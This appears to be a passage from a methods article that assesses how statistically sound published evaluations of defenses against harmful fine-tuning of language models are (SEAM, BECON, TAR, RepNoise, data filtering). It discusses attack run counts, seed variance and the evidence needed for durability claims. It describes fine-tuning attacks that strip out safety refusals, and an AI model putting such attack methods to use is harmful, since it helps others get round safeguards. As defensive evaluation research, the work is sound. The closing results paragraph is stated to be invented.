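| SEAM (Wang and colleagues) | 20 in one test, otherwise not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Classifier trained on BeaverTails | Comparison with GPT-4o | Standard deviation, in one test | Not stated (rivals' scores are only plotted) |
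| BECON, fine-tuning service (Nguyen and colleagues) | 3 | Not stated | 699 prompts | BeaverTails QA-Moderation classifier | Agreement with people reported by the classifier's developers | None in the main tables; standard deviation in some others | 0.14 points |
| BECON, open weights (Nguyen and colleagues) | 1, or 3 at two settings | Not stated | 699 prompts | Same | Same | Standard deviation at two settings | 0.14 points, in a ranking |
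| Data filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | 4 runs, seeds not stated | Not stated | 868 and 1,076 questions | None | Not needed | Standard deviation across two attack methods | Not stated (results are plotted) |
| *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower and colleagues) | 1 | 1 | 1,000 prompts | Fine-tuned StrongREJECT | Not stated | None | Not applicable |

None of the papers measures the effects of attack seeds and defense seeds separately. In the BECON paper, the defended Llama-2 models had an average harmful score of 0.67% before any attack, with a standard deviation of 0.22 points over three seeds. An attack seed can't change a score measured before the attack, so the seeds may have produced different defended models. But random variation in the responses could produce a spread of about 0.3 points by itself, so the observed spread isn't enough to show that they did.

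Papers also tend to use repeated runs for a side question rather than the main comparison. Wang and colleagues ran SEAM and the undefended model with twenty seeds, but report no spread for the rival defenses. The twenty-seed test is enough to show that SEAM reduces harmfulness under those attacks. It is much weaker evidence on whether SEAM beats another defense that also scores low.

Some reported improvements are tiny. Nguyen and colleagues write that one component of BECON slightly improves on Booster, with a harmful score of 8.92% compared with 9.06%. With 699 prompts and three seeds, the difference is about three responses out of 2,097.

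The checks on judges are also limited. Nguyen and colleagues did no human labelling for BECON. They rely on earlier tests in which the classifier agreed with people 80% to 100% of the time, depending on which model wrote the responses. Wang and colleagues compared their classifier with GPT-4o, which scored the undefended model 3 to 7 points lower than the classifier did after each attack and gave SEAM at most 2%. Two automated judges can share mistakes, but shared mistakes are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 40 points between SEAM and the undefended model.

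### How the data-filtering study tested its models

O'Brien and colleagues started from the idea that fine-tuning can't quickly give a model knowledge it never had. Their filter searched each document for a list of suspect terms. The stricter version dropped any document with at least two of those terms, which removed about 8% of the pretraining data. In the milder version, a small language model checked the flagged documents in the last part of training and restored some of them. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered data, using the same total amount of text.

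Deep Ignorance measures biological knowledge with questions from WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice test also used for TAR. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the original questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. The first test therefore excludes questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone, which leaves 868. A second test, with 1,076 questions, keeps the model from comparing the choices by calculating separately how probable it finds each answer.

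The two formats sometimes gave different results. Attacks that alter a model's internal activations worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice questions but not on the second format. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the model learned general tricks for multiple-choice questions from these attacks. Researchers who used only multiple-choice questions could have mistaken those tricks for recovered knowledge.

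The main fine-tuning attack trained each model on about 305 million tokens (short pieces of text) of biology papers over roughly 10,000 steps. Each model went through four runs, two with full fine-tuning and two with LoRA, and the paper plots the mean and standard deviation of all four. The filtered models resisted the attack far longer than models protected by circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal representations of harmful text.

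That standard deviation mixes the effect of the seed with the effect of the fine-tuning method. Suppose both full fine-tuning runs ended at 30% accuracy and both LoRA runs at 40%. The standard deviation would be 5.8 points even though changing the seed had no effect. A reader who took it for variation between seeds would think the attacks were unreliable, when an attacker could choose LoRA and get 40% every time.

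Two runs per method are also very few for a claim about durability. If an attack fails in both runs, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is still 78%. A well-funded team could afford more runs, but they would not be cheap. Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, so twenty runs would take about two weeks on the same hardware.

Results for filtered models should still be steadier than for TAR, because a filtered model has to learn the material from the attacker's data, which should be more gradual than restoring knowledge that is still in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues found that training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' scores. This supports the view that the knowledge was missing rather than hidden.

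They also found that none of the defenses held when they fine-tuned the models and then supplied a passage containing the answer. They don't present 10,000 steps as a large obstacle in itself, since anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They think collecting good attack data may be harder, as the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

### Sorting the claims

The table below sorts claims from these papers, along with two about RepNoise, by how well the reported runs support them. "Undetermined" means that the reported runs would be unsurprising whether the claim was true or false, not that the claim is probably false.

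| Claim | Runs behind it | Group |
|---|---|---|
| SEAM lowers harmfulness under five tested attacks on Llama-2-7B | 20 per attack | Supported |
| One component of BECON lowers harmfulness on Qwen2-7B in a fine-tuning service | 3 per dataset | Supported |
| Adding BECON to an unlearning method slows the recovery of biosecurity knowledge | 3 | Supported, if the spread is below about 11 points |
| BECON has the lowest harmful score in eight of nine fine-tuning service tests | 3 per test | Undetermined for about half the tests |
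| BECON is the only defense among the best three in every open-weight test | 1 per test | Undetermined |
| TAR keeps more refusals than ordinary safety training after an attack | Not stated, 5 attacks | Undetermined |
| Filtered models resist 10,000 steps of harmful fine-tuning | 2 per attack method | Undetermined as a claim about every run |
| Attackers cannot remove TAR's safeguard even after thousands of steps | Not stated | Contradicted by reruns |
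| RepNoise still refuses after training on 10,000 harmful examples | 1 | Contradicted by reruns |
| RepNoise resists better than BECON at two middling attack strengths | 1 per setting | Contradicted by reruns |

Three seeds were enough to support Nguyen and colleagues' claim about the part of BECON that makes the error surface unevenly curved. They found that it lowered the harmful score by 10.9 to 26.6 points across three datasets. The smallest drop was from 14.54% to 3.62%, with a standard deviation of 1.47 points for the defended model. If ordinary safety training varies by the same amount, the standard error of the difference is 1.2 points, so the drop is about nine standard errors. Nguyen and colleagues give no spread for ordinary training, but its standard deviation would have to exceed about 4 points to make this drop non-significant. On the other two datasets, it would have to be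 around 10 points.

The eight-of-nine claim is harder to classify. In the eight tests that BECON won, its lead over the next-best defense ranged from 0.6 to 15.0 points. If every defense has a spread of about 1.2 points, the average for that BECON component, a lead must exceed about 2.6 points to be significant with three seeds per defense. Four of the eight leads do. Correcting for nine comparisons raises the threshold to about 5.2 points, and only two leads exceed it, both on Gemma-2-9B.

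But the results are better evidence that BECON usually beats Booster in the fine-tuning service setting than they are for most of the individual wins. Nguyen and colleagues compared the two defenses on six models, and BECON had the lower harmful score on all six when averaged over the three datasets. If each defense were equally likely to come out ahead on any model, one of them would win on all six about 3% of the time. This is moderate evidence, though BECON's developers ran both defenses and may have tuned their own more carefully.

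In response to the conference checklist's question about error bars or other evidence of significance, Nguyen and colleagues point partly to the breadth of their experiments. Breadth is useful when the same defense wins across many independent settings. It doesn't make a close result in one setting more reliable, and it doesn't help when the winner keeps changing, as it does between BECON and Booster in the open-weight tests.

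The open-weight ranking shows that a claim based on close results can be fragile. BECON was among the best three of five defenses in every test, while Booster fell outside the top three at two learning rates. At one, it lost third place to RepNoise by 56.22% to 56.08%, a difference of one response out of 699. At the other, it lost to BECON by six responses.

TAR's refusal result is also undetermined, but here because nobody seems to have measured the run-to-run spread for this version of TAR. Tamirisa and colleagues reported an average attack success rate over five attacks of 63.9% with TAR and 72.5% with ordinary safety training. If they ran each attack once, the 8.6-point difference is significant only if the spread is below about 7 points, and the biosecurity version varied much more than that in reruns. The preprint's text also gives TAR's rate as 61.7%, a discrepancy equal to about a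 quarter of the reported benefit. Two of the other defenses in the comparison used different base models, so their scores reflect the model as well as the defense.

TAR's broadest claim, in the preprint's abstract, covers every attack of up to thousands of steps, so a few successful reruns by Qi and colleagues were enough to contradict it. The preprint also reported that TAR did not withstand LoRA, so the abstract claimed more than the paper's results supported.

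The reruns do not rule out the weaker claim that TAR has a large average benefit, since that can be true even if a few attacks succeed. In the preprint, average biosecurity accuracy after an attack was 31.3% with TAR and 57.2% with the next-best method. The later version of the paper still reported a large average benefit.

Only claims that someone has retested can be in the contradicted group, so a defense that nobody else can rerun may look better than RepNoise or TAR simply because it hasn't been retested.

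### Why failures are easier to prove than durability

One successful attack shows that a particular defended model can fail. A claim that the model is durable covers every run an attacker could make within the stated limits, but the researchers have tried only a few of those runs. Even if dozens of runs in a row fail, an attack could still work occasionally.

SEAM reports both kinds of result. For their main attacks, Wang and colleagues counted the model as compromised if its harmfulness score exceeded 10% while its general ability stayed above 30%. In a separate test, they mixed harmful examples into ordinary training data. When a fifth of the data was harmful, the model defended with SEAM scored 9.5% for harmfulness and 50.8% for general ability. The undefended model scored 76.6% for harmfulness, so SEAM clearly helped.

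It is much less certain whether SEAM passed its own test. The SEAM paper reports one score, half a point below the limit. In the repeated runs where SEAM kept some of its general ability, the spread of its scores was about 1 point. If the spread is similar here, a new run would have roughly a one-in-three chance of crossing the limit.

In another test, SEAM did fail the standard that Wang and colleagues used for their main attacks. They built the defense using half of the harm categories in BeaverTails and attacked it with the others. At the lowest learning rate, harmfulness reached 11.7% and general ability was 49.7%. They describe SEAM as still effective in this test, and it did lower harmfulness from the undefended model's 27.1%, but one such run is enough to show that the defended model can be compromised by their standard.

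A reported failure still needs checking. The score has to exceed the limit by more than the scoring error, and 11.7% may not. With 1,000 test prompts, the standard error would be up to 1 point. The researchers must also have built the defense properly, since the failure of a badly built one is little evidence about the method.

### What happens when the attack simply continues

*A Few Steps Further* mostly reports that defenses fail, so it can establish a lot with one seed. Zloczower and colleagues reviewed fifteen defenses and argued that all of them prepare the model for a limited attacker. Some defenses protect against small changes to the model's weights or internal representations, and some remove useful structure from its current representations of harmful text. Others train the model against a short simulated attack or tie harmful learning to a loss of general ability. Nothing maintains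 the protection after release, so they predicted that an attacker could wear it down by training for longer.

They tested this with six of the defenses. Vaccine and Booster were two of them. The others were:

- VAA, which gives extra weight during safety training to examples whose refusals are most easily forgotten.
- SAM-unlearning, which trains the model to forget harmful responses in a way that should survive small weight changes.
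- CTRAP, which trains the model so that a harmful update makes it produce a useless error message.
- SDD, which teaches the model to answer harmful prompts with fluent but unrelated text.

The paper applies each defense to Llama-2-7B, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Zephyr-7B, for a total of 24 defended models. It attacks each one at three learning rates, training for three passes through 9,000 harmful examples, and runs the same attacks on the undefended models. At 21 points during each run, it measures harmfulness on 1,000 prompts and general ability on 600 questions.

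Harmfulness rose in all 72 defended runs, by 0.02 to 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an average rise of 0.37. Most of the defenses didn't delay the attack much, since harmfulness usually rose during the first pass through the data, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model.

The count of 72 out of 72 is weaker evidence than it appears. A model that refuses nearly everything can hardly become safer. Vaccine on Llama-2, for example, started at 0.013, so almost any change would have been a rise. The 72 runs are also related, because they come from 24 defended models, all built and attacked with the same seed number, and the attacks probably used the same data order. The 21 measurements within a run don't count as separate runs.

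The size of the rises is better evidence. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, all six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model ended at 0.528. Those six models failed against this attack, and more seeds could not reverse that. The judge may be a weakness, because it wrongly flagged many harmless responses in the jailbreak study by Schwinn and colleagues. But its errors could hide a large benefit only if they differed a lot between defended and undefended models.

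A more harmful model isn't always more useful to an attacker, because the attack can also damage the model's general ability. When Zloczower and colleagues attacked VAA on Qwen3 at the highest learning rate, harmfulness peaked at 0.36 and then fell to 0.24, while general ability dropped from 0.46 to 0.26, so the attack largely ruined the model. When they attacked Vaccine on Llama-2, harmfulness rose to 0.39 and general ability improved from 0.45 to 0.54, which is the result an attacker wants.

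We can't tell from these results which defense is best. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six final scores differ by at most 0.012, and the standard error from the choice of prompts alone could be as large as 0.016. Larger gaps elsewhere could depend on the seed, as RepNoise's lead over BECON did, and nobody has measured the spread across seeds for most of these six defenses.

Differences in how Zloczower and colleagues built the defenses also affect any ranking. They chose settings for four defenses by testing harmfulness and general ability, but used the last saved version of Booster and CTRAP. They also adapted SAM-unlearning, which was designed to remove biosecurity knowledge, to prevent harmful responses. A poor result could come from any of these choices rather than from the defense method.

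VAA on Zephyr was the one clear exception. Its harmfulness rose slightly but never exceeded 0.069 at any of the three learning rates. This is a durability result, so having only one seed matters much more. One failed run at a given learning rate is compatible with an attack that works up to 95% of the time. Combining the three learning rates lowers the bound to 63%, but that bound applies only to their average success rate. VAA on Zephyr was also the best result among 24 defended models, which makes luck a more likely explanation.

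VAA also sharply reduced Zephyr's general ability, from 0.66 to 0.43 before the attack began. By the end of the attack at the highest learning rate, it had fallen to 0.38. VAA did not keep harmfulness this low on the other three models. It may suit Zephyr unusually well, or the result may reflect a lucky build and data order. Zloczower and colleagues also note that three passes through the data is a limited attack, so a defense that holds for that long might still fail later.

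## What should a credible report on a defense contain?

Researchers have proposed several rules for reporting on defenses, but hardly any specify how many attack runs are needed to support a claim. Qi and colleagues recommend repeating experiments with different seeds, but they don't say how many seeds to use. They also recommend using several safety measures and checking how much a defense reduces the model's usefulness. They want each paper to state which changes to the model its defense should withstand, and they want researchers to design attacks specifically for that defense.

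Fraser and colleagues add that an experiment should change one thing at a time. For example, training on two datasets of different sizes for the same number of epochs also changes the number of training steps. They recommend reporting all training and generation settings, and testing every generation setting that users can change. Temperature is one such setting for open-weight models, since the attacker chooses it. Safety benchmark papers have used temperatures from 0.01 to 1.0, so two published scores can differ because of temperature alone.

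An attack may fail because it was too weak. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defenses against inputs altered to fool a model, Carlini and colleagues recommend verifying that an attack has converged, meaning that running it longer would not change the result. Hossain and colleagues tried two ways to strengthen an attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Adding more optimizers to the search didn't help, but increasing the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 raised the best harmfulness scores from about 0.63 to about 0.7. A defense tested only against the smaller dataset would have faced a weaker attack than was possible.

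### What conferences require

Machine learning conferences ask about repeated runs but accept papers without them. NAACL's *Reproducibility Checklist* (2021) included the exact number of training and evaluation runs and summary statistics such as the mean and variance. ICML (2024) asked authors whether they had reported error bars, for example across seeds. NeurIPS (2026) rejects any paper that leaves out its checklist, but authors may answer "No" to a question if they explain why. Its example of a proper justification is that error bars would require too much computation. AISTATS requires its checklist only for the final version of an accepted paper. None of these questions sets a minimum number of runs.

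Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, criticizes how the NeurIPS question has grown. The conference added statistical significance to it in 2023 and guidance on which sources of variation the error bars capture in 2024. Recht considers the original question reasonable because it is useful to know whether a result is stable or wildly variable. Whether the result is stable is also the most important thing to know about a fine-tuning attack, and a paper with only one run can't show this, however detailed the rules about error bars are.

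### What the benchmarks require

A shared benchmark could require repeated runs, but the two closest candidates don't. TamperBench runs 40 trials for each model and attack, but the trials use different settings, and Hossain and colleagues describe no reruns of the winning setting.

The other is *TamperTest*, a workshop paper by Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026). It fine-tunes each model for 500 steps and tests it every 100. At each point, it multiplies the model's safety (the error rate on biosecurity questions) by its capability (the average accuracy on three general tests). The final score is the area under the curve of this product over the fine-tuning steps, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The score can distinguish a model that stays safe for 400 steps from one that fails at step 50, which a single test at the end can't do.

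But the paper doesn't mention seeds or repeated runs, and each test has only 100 questions. It reports that a Llama 3 model defended with latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal representations during training, outperforms an undefended model, 0.321 to 0.316. Halving the attack's batch size changed the undefended model's score by 0.022, more than four times that gap. The undefended model was also a later version, Llama 3.1, so the comparison doesn't isolate the defense's effect.

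Dahlgren and Muhamed consider their rankings robust because scores range from 0.145 to 0.358 across the eleven models. That is reasonable for models far apart in the ranking but not for close ones, since the smaller batch size alone would move the undefended model from fifth place to sixth.

Even one repeat run can be enough to show readers that close comparisons may be unreliable. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals* (2026), a defense paper, includes two independent runs of its default configuration. The two runs gave harm scores of 24 and 32 before the attack, refusal rates of 20% and 40% after it (a difference of only two responses), and combined resilience scores of 72 and 81. The paper acknowledges that this variation is as large as several of its differences between methods, and lists more prompts and more seeds as the first improvements to make.

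### Minimum requirements for three kinds of claim

The requirements in this table are derived from the measurements and calculations in the earlier sections. No conference or benchmark has adopted them. Here *σ* is the run-to-run spread and *δ* is the smallest difference that matters in practice.

| | The defense can be broken | It beats another defense on average | It survives a stated attack budget |
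|---|---|---|---|
| Attack runs | One success | About 15.7(*σ*/*δ*)² per defense, and at least five | About 58 failures in a row for each try the attacker gets |
| Interval | 95% interval for the attacked model's ASR, all of it above the harm threshold | 95% *t* interval for the difference | 95% upper bound on the chance of success per run |
| Judge check | People label a sample of responses judged harmful | People label a random sample from each defense | People label a sample that includes responses judged harmless |
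| Undefended model | Same attack, to compare harmfulness and general ability | Same attack and prompts, to show how much each defense helps | Same attack, which has to succeed |
| Wording it allows | "This attack makes this defended model harmful." | "Under this attack, average ASR is lower by *x* points (95% interval *a* to *b*)." | "An attacker with *k* tries of this attack has less than a 5% chance of success." |

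To show that a defense can be broken, a team should save the attacked model and score it again on new prompts. The result applies to that defended model, not to every model built with the same method.

A report that compares averages should include at least five runs per defense. With only three, a rank test can't reach significance. If the report makes a claim about the two methods themselves, it should use a newly built model for every run, or several builds of each defense with a few attacks on each.

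Some evidence from another field suggests that builds can differ greatly. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that small changes to an input can't change the model's answer. Across ten seeds, it had a standard deviation of 28.8 percentage points, and the best and worst models were 83 points apart. The paper contrasts this with an earlier study of 50 image classifiers whose accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 points. Certified robustness is a different kind of protection from resistance to fine-tuning attacks, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a defense is stable across seeds just because the model's ordinary accuracy is.

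A team that reimplements a rival's defense should also show that its version works against some attack. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a poor result comes from a weak defense or a faulty reimplementation. Hossain and colleagues showed that their version of Booster lowered harmfulness after a LoRA attack from 0.18 to 0.03. They found no benefit from another defense, RSN-Tune, with either their own code or the original.

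Claims that a defense survived an attack need the most care. The same attack has to succeed on the undefended model, since otherwise its failure is no evidence for the defense. The report should state how many tries and training steps the attacker was allowed and which methods were permitted, including whether the attacker could use LoRA. It also helps if someone other than the developers runs the attacks. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, who found that papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but that the best defenses withstood only several hundred when outsiders tested them.

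A team that can't afford 58 runs per try can still report the upper bound for the runs it did.

### Dividing a fixed budget between runs and prompts

Suppose a team has 10 GPU-hours for each defense, one attack run takes an hour, and generating and judging 1,000 responses takes another hour. The table gives the standard error of the average ASR, assuming that ASR is about one-third and that every run uses the same prompts. Nguyen and colleagues measured the spreads for RepNoise and BECON, here at 20 epochs, and Wang and colleagues measured the spread for undefended Llama-2-7B under their weakest attack.

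| Attack runs | Prompts | RepNoise (spread 14.8) | Undefended Llama-2 (spread 6.5) | BECON (spread 1.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,000 | 14.8 | 6.5 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 10.5 | 4.7 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 6.8 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 250 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 3.0 |

Running the attack five times instead of once cuts the standard error for RepNoise by more than half. It barely changes the precision for BECON, so the team loses nothing by repeating the attack.

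A single run also gives no estimate of the spread. A standard error calculated from its 9,000 prompts alone would be 0.5 points, which for RepNoise is about thirty times too small.

The number of prompts that minimizes the standard error is

*n* = (*s*/*σ*) × √*N*,

where *s* is the standard deviation of the yes-or-no labels, here 47 points, and *N* is the number of responses the team could score if it spent the whole budget on scoring, here 10,000. This gives about 320 prompts and seven or eight runs for RepNoise, and about 2,800 prompts and two or three runs for BECON. The cost of training doesn't affect the best number of prompts, only how many runs the team can afford with them.

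In practice, two runs are too few even for a defense as steady as BECON. The *t* multiplier for a 95% interval is 12.7 with two runs and 2.78 with five, so two runs give a much wider interval despite their slightly smaller standard error. At these costs, five runs on 1,000 prompts is a good default for a team that doesn't yet know how much results vary between runs.

### When repeated runs seem too expensive

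Repeated runs take money and energy, as Fraser and colleagues acknowledge, but a comparison between two defenses is hard to interpret without them. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* describes repeated seeds as a control condition rather than an additional experiment, because they show how much the score changes when the method stays the same. Reporting a three-point improvement without that control assumes that the noise is much smaller than three points.

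Fraser and colleagues also ask reviewers to weigh single runs of five models against five runs of one model. The better choice depends on the claim. Suppose a defense's true benefit varies between models with a standard deviation of 5 points, and results vary between runs of the same model with a standard deviation of 5 points, both with and without the defense. For estimating the average benefit across models, testing five models once each gives a standard error of 3.9 points, compared with 5.9 for testing one model five times. For estimating the benefit on one particular model, five runs of that model give a standard error of 3.2 points, compared with 7.1 for a single run.

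A team with a broad claim can reasonably test five models once each, as long as it calculates the interval from the five differences and doesn't interpret each one separately. If the defense fails on one model, the team can't tell whether the model or the seed was responsible. A good compromise is to repeat the attack four more times on one of the models, which the team chooses before seeing any results.

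Testing in stages can save a lot of computing time. The first stage tries many attack settings with one seed each, and the second repeats the most harmful setting with new seeds. A team testing survival might plan 59 runs for the second stage, enough to put the chance of success per run below 5% if none succeeds, but it can stop at the first confirmed success. If the attack works 20% of the time, that takes five runs on average. The team can therefore rule out a fragile defense in a few runs, and needs all 59 only if the defense keeps holding. First-stage runs shouldn't count toward the 59, because they used other settings or helped to choose the one being repeated.

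Smaller models are useful for finding an unstable defense early and for a first estimate of the spread between runs, but their harmfulness scores don't carry over directly to larger models. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, average harmfulness after malicious attacks was 0.76 for the smallest Qwen3 base model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and 0.84 for the 8-billion-parameter model. The two refused at similar rates, 12% and 10%. The smaller model scored lower mainly because its harmful answers were less specific and convincing, so its lower score partly reflects a lack of ability. None of the studies discussed here measured how an attack's run-to-run spread changes with model size.

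Releasing the score from every run takes almost no effort. Without the individual scores that Nguyen and colleagues listed, readers couldn't see that RepNoise's lead over BECON came from a single seed. Other teams can also combine such scores to plan their own studies. A useful release would list the attack seed, the defended model, the settings and the ASR for each run. It doesn't have to include the attacked models or their harmful responses.

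*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026), a paper on a classifier that detects hidden instructions, summarizes its results clearly. It averages the results across test suites within each of four training seeds. It then reports the mean, standard deviation and 95% *t* interval across seeds, along with the formula, so readers know what varied and how many independent results there were.

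Developers can also save other researchers work by releasing the defended models, as the RepNoise and TAR teams did. Releasing several builds would be better, since outside researchers could then measure how much they vary. Five builds of Booster would take only about nine hours.

### What remains out of reach for the largest models

A team can still show that safeguards fail on a very large model, because one successful attack is enough. Hossain and colleagues ran up to 30 trials per attack on undefended models with 32 and 70 billion parameters. The highest harmfulness scores under harmful LoRA training were 0.86 and 0.93, so these models were at least as easy to break as smaller ones. They did not test defended models of this size.

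Showing that a defense survives would take far more compute. Assuming 100 GPU-hours per run, 59 runs would take 5,900 GPU-hours, and the 290 runs needed for an attacker with five tries would take 29,000. Many teams could manage only five runs, which would leave the upper bound on the attack's success rate at 45% even if every run failed. The spread across seeds in smaller models can help with planning, but it can't lower that bound.

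Comparing defense methods at this scale is even harder because it requires several builds of each. For a defense that filters the pretraining data, every new build requires repeating the pretraining. Developers of the largest models will probably have only one build, so they should limit their claims to that model.

The cost is less of a problem for small models offered through a fine-tuning service. At the price Fraser and colleagues paid to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca, 59 jobs would cost about $1,030. Outside researchers risk having their accounts flagged, but a provider could run these tests itself.

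### A model results paragraph

This example shows how a paper could report both a comparison and a survival claim. Every name and number in it is invented.

> We built five versions of Defense A and five of Defense B from the 8-billion-parameter Model M, using a different seed for each. We attacked every version four times with 1,000 steps of LoRA training on harmful data. The attack seed controlled both the data order and the adapter's starting values. Each attacked model answered the same 1,000 new prompts once at temperature 0.7. We averaged the four attacks on each version, then averaged across versions. ASR was 24.0% for Defense A and 38.0% for Defense B, with standard deviations between versions of 4.0 and 6.0 points. The difference was 14.0 points (95% Welch *t* interval 6.4 to 21.6). Five runs of the same attack on the undefended model gave an average ASR of 81.0% (95% *t* interval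 79.1% to 82.9%). For each defense, two people labeled 200 randomly chosen responses. Their labels gave an ASR 2 points higher than the judge's for Defense A and 3 points higher for Defense B, so errors by the judge are unlikely to explain the difference. We then used 59 new seeds to attack the version of Defense A that we are releasing. We had decided in advance to count an ASR above 50% as a success. No run exceeded 37%, so the 95% upper bound on the chance of success is 5% per run, or 22% for an attacker with five tries. These bounds apply only to this attack on this version. We did not test longer training or full fine-tuning. We have released the seed, settings and ASR for every run.
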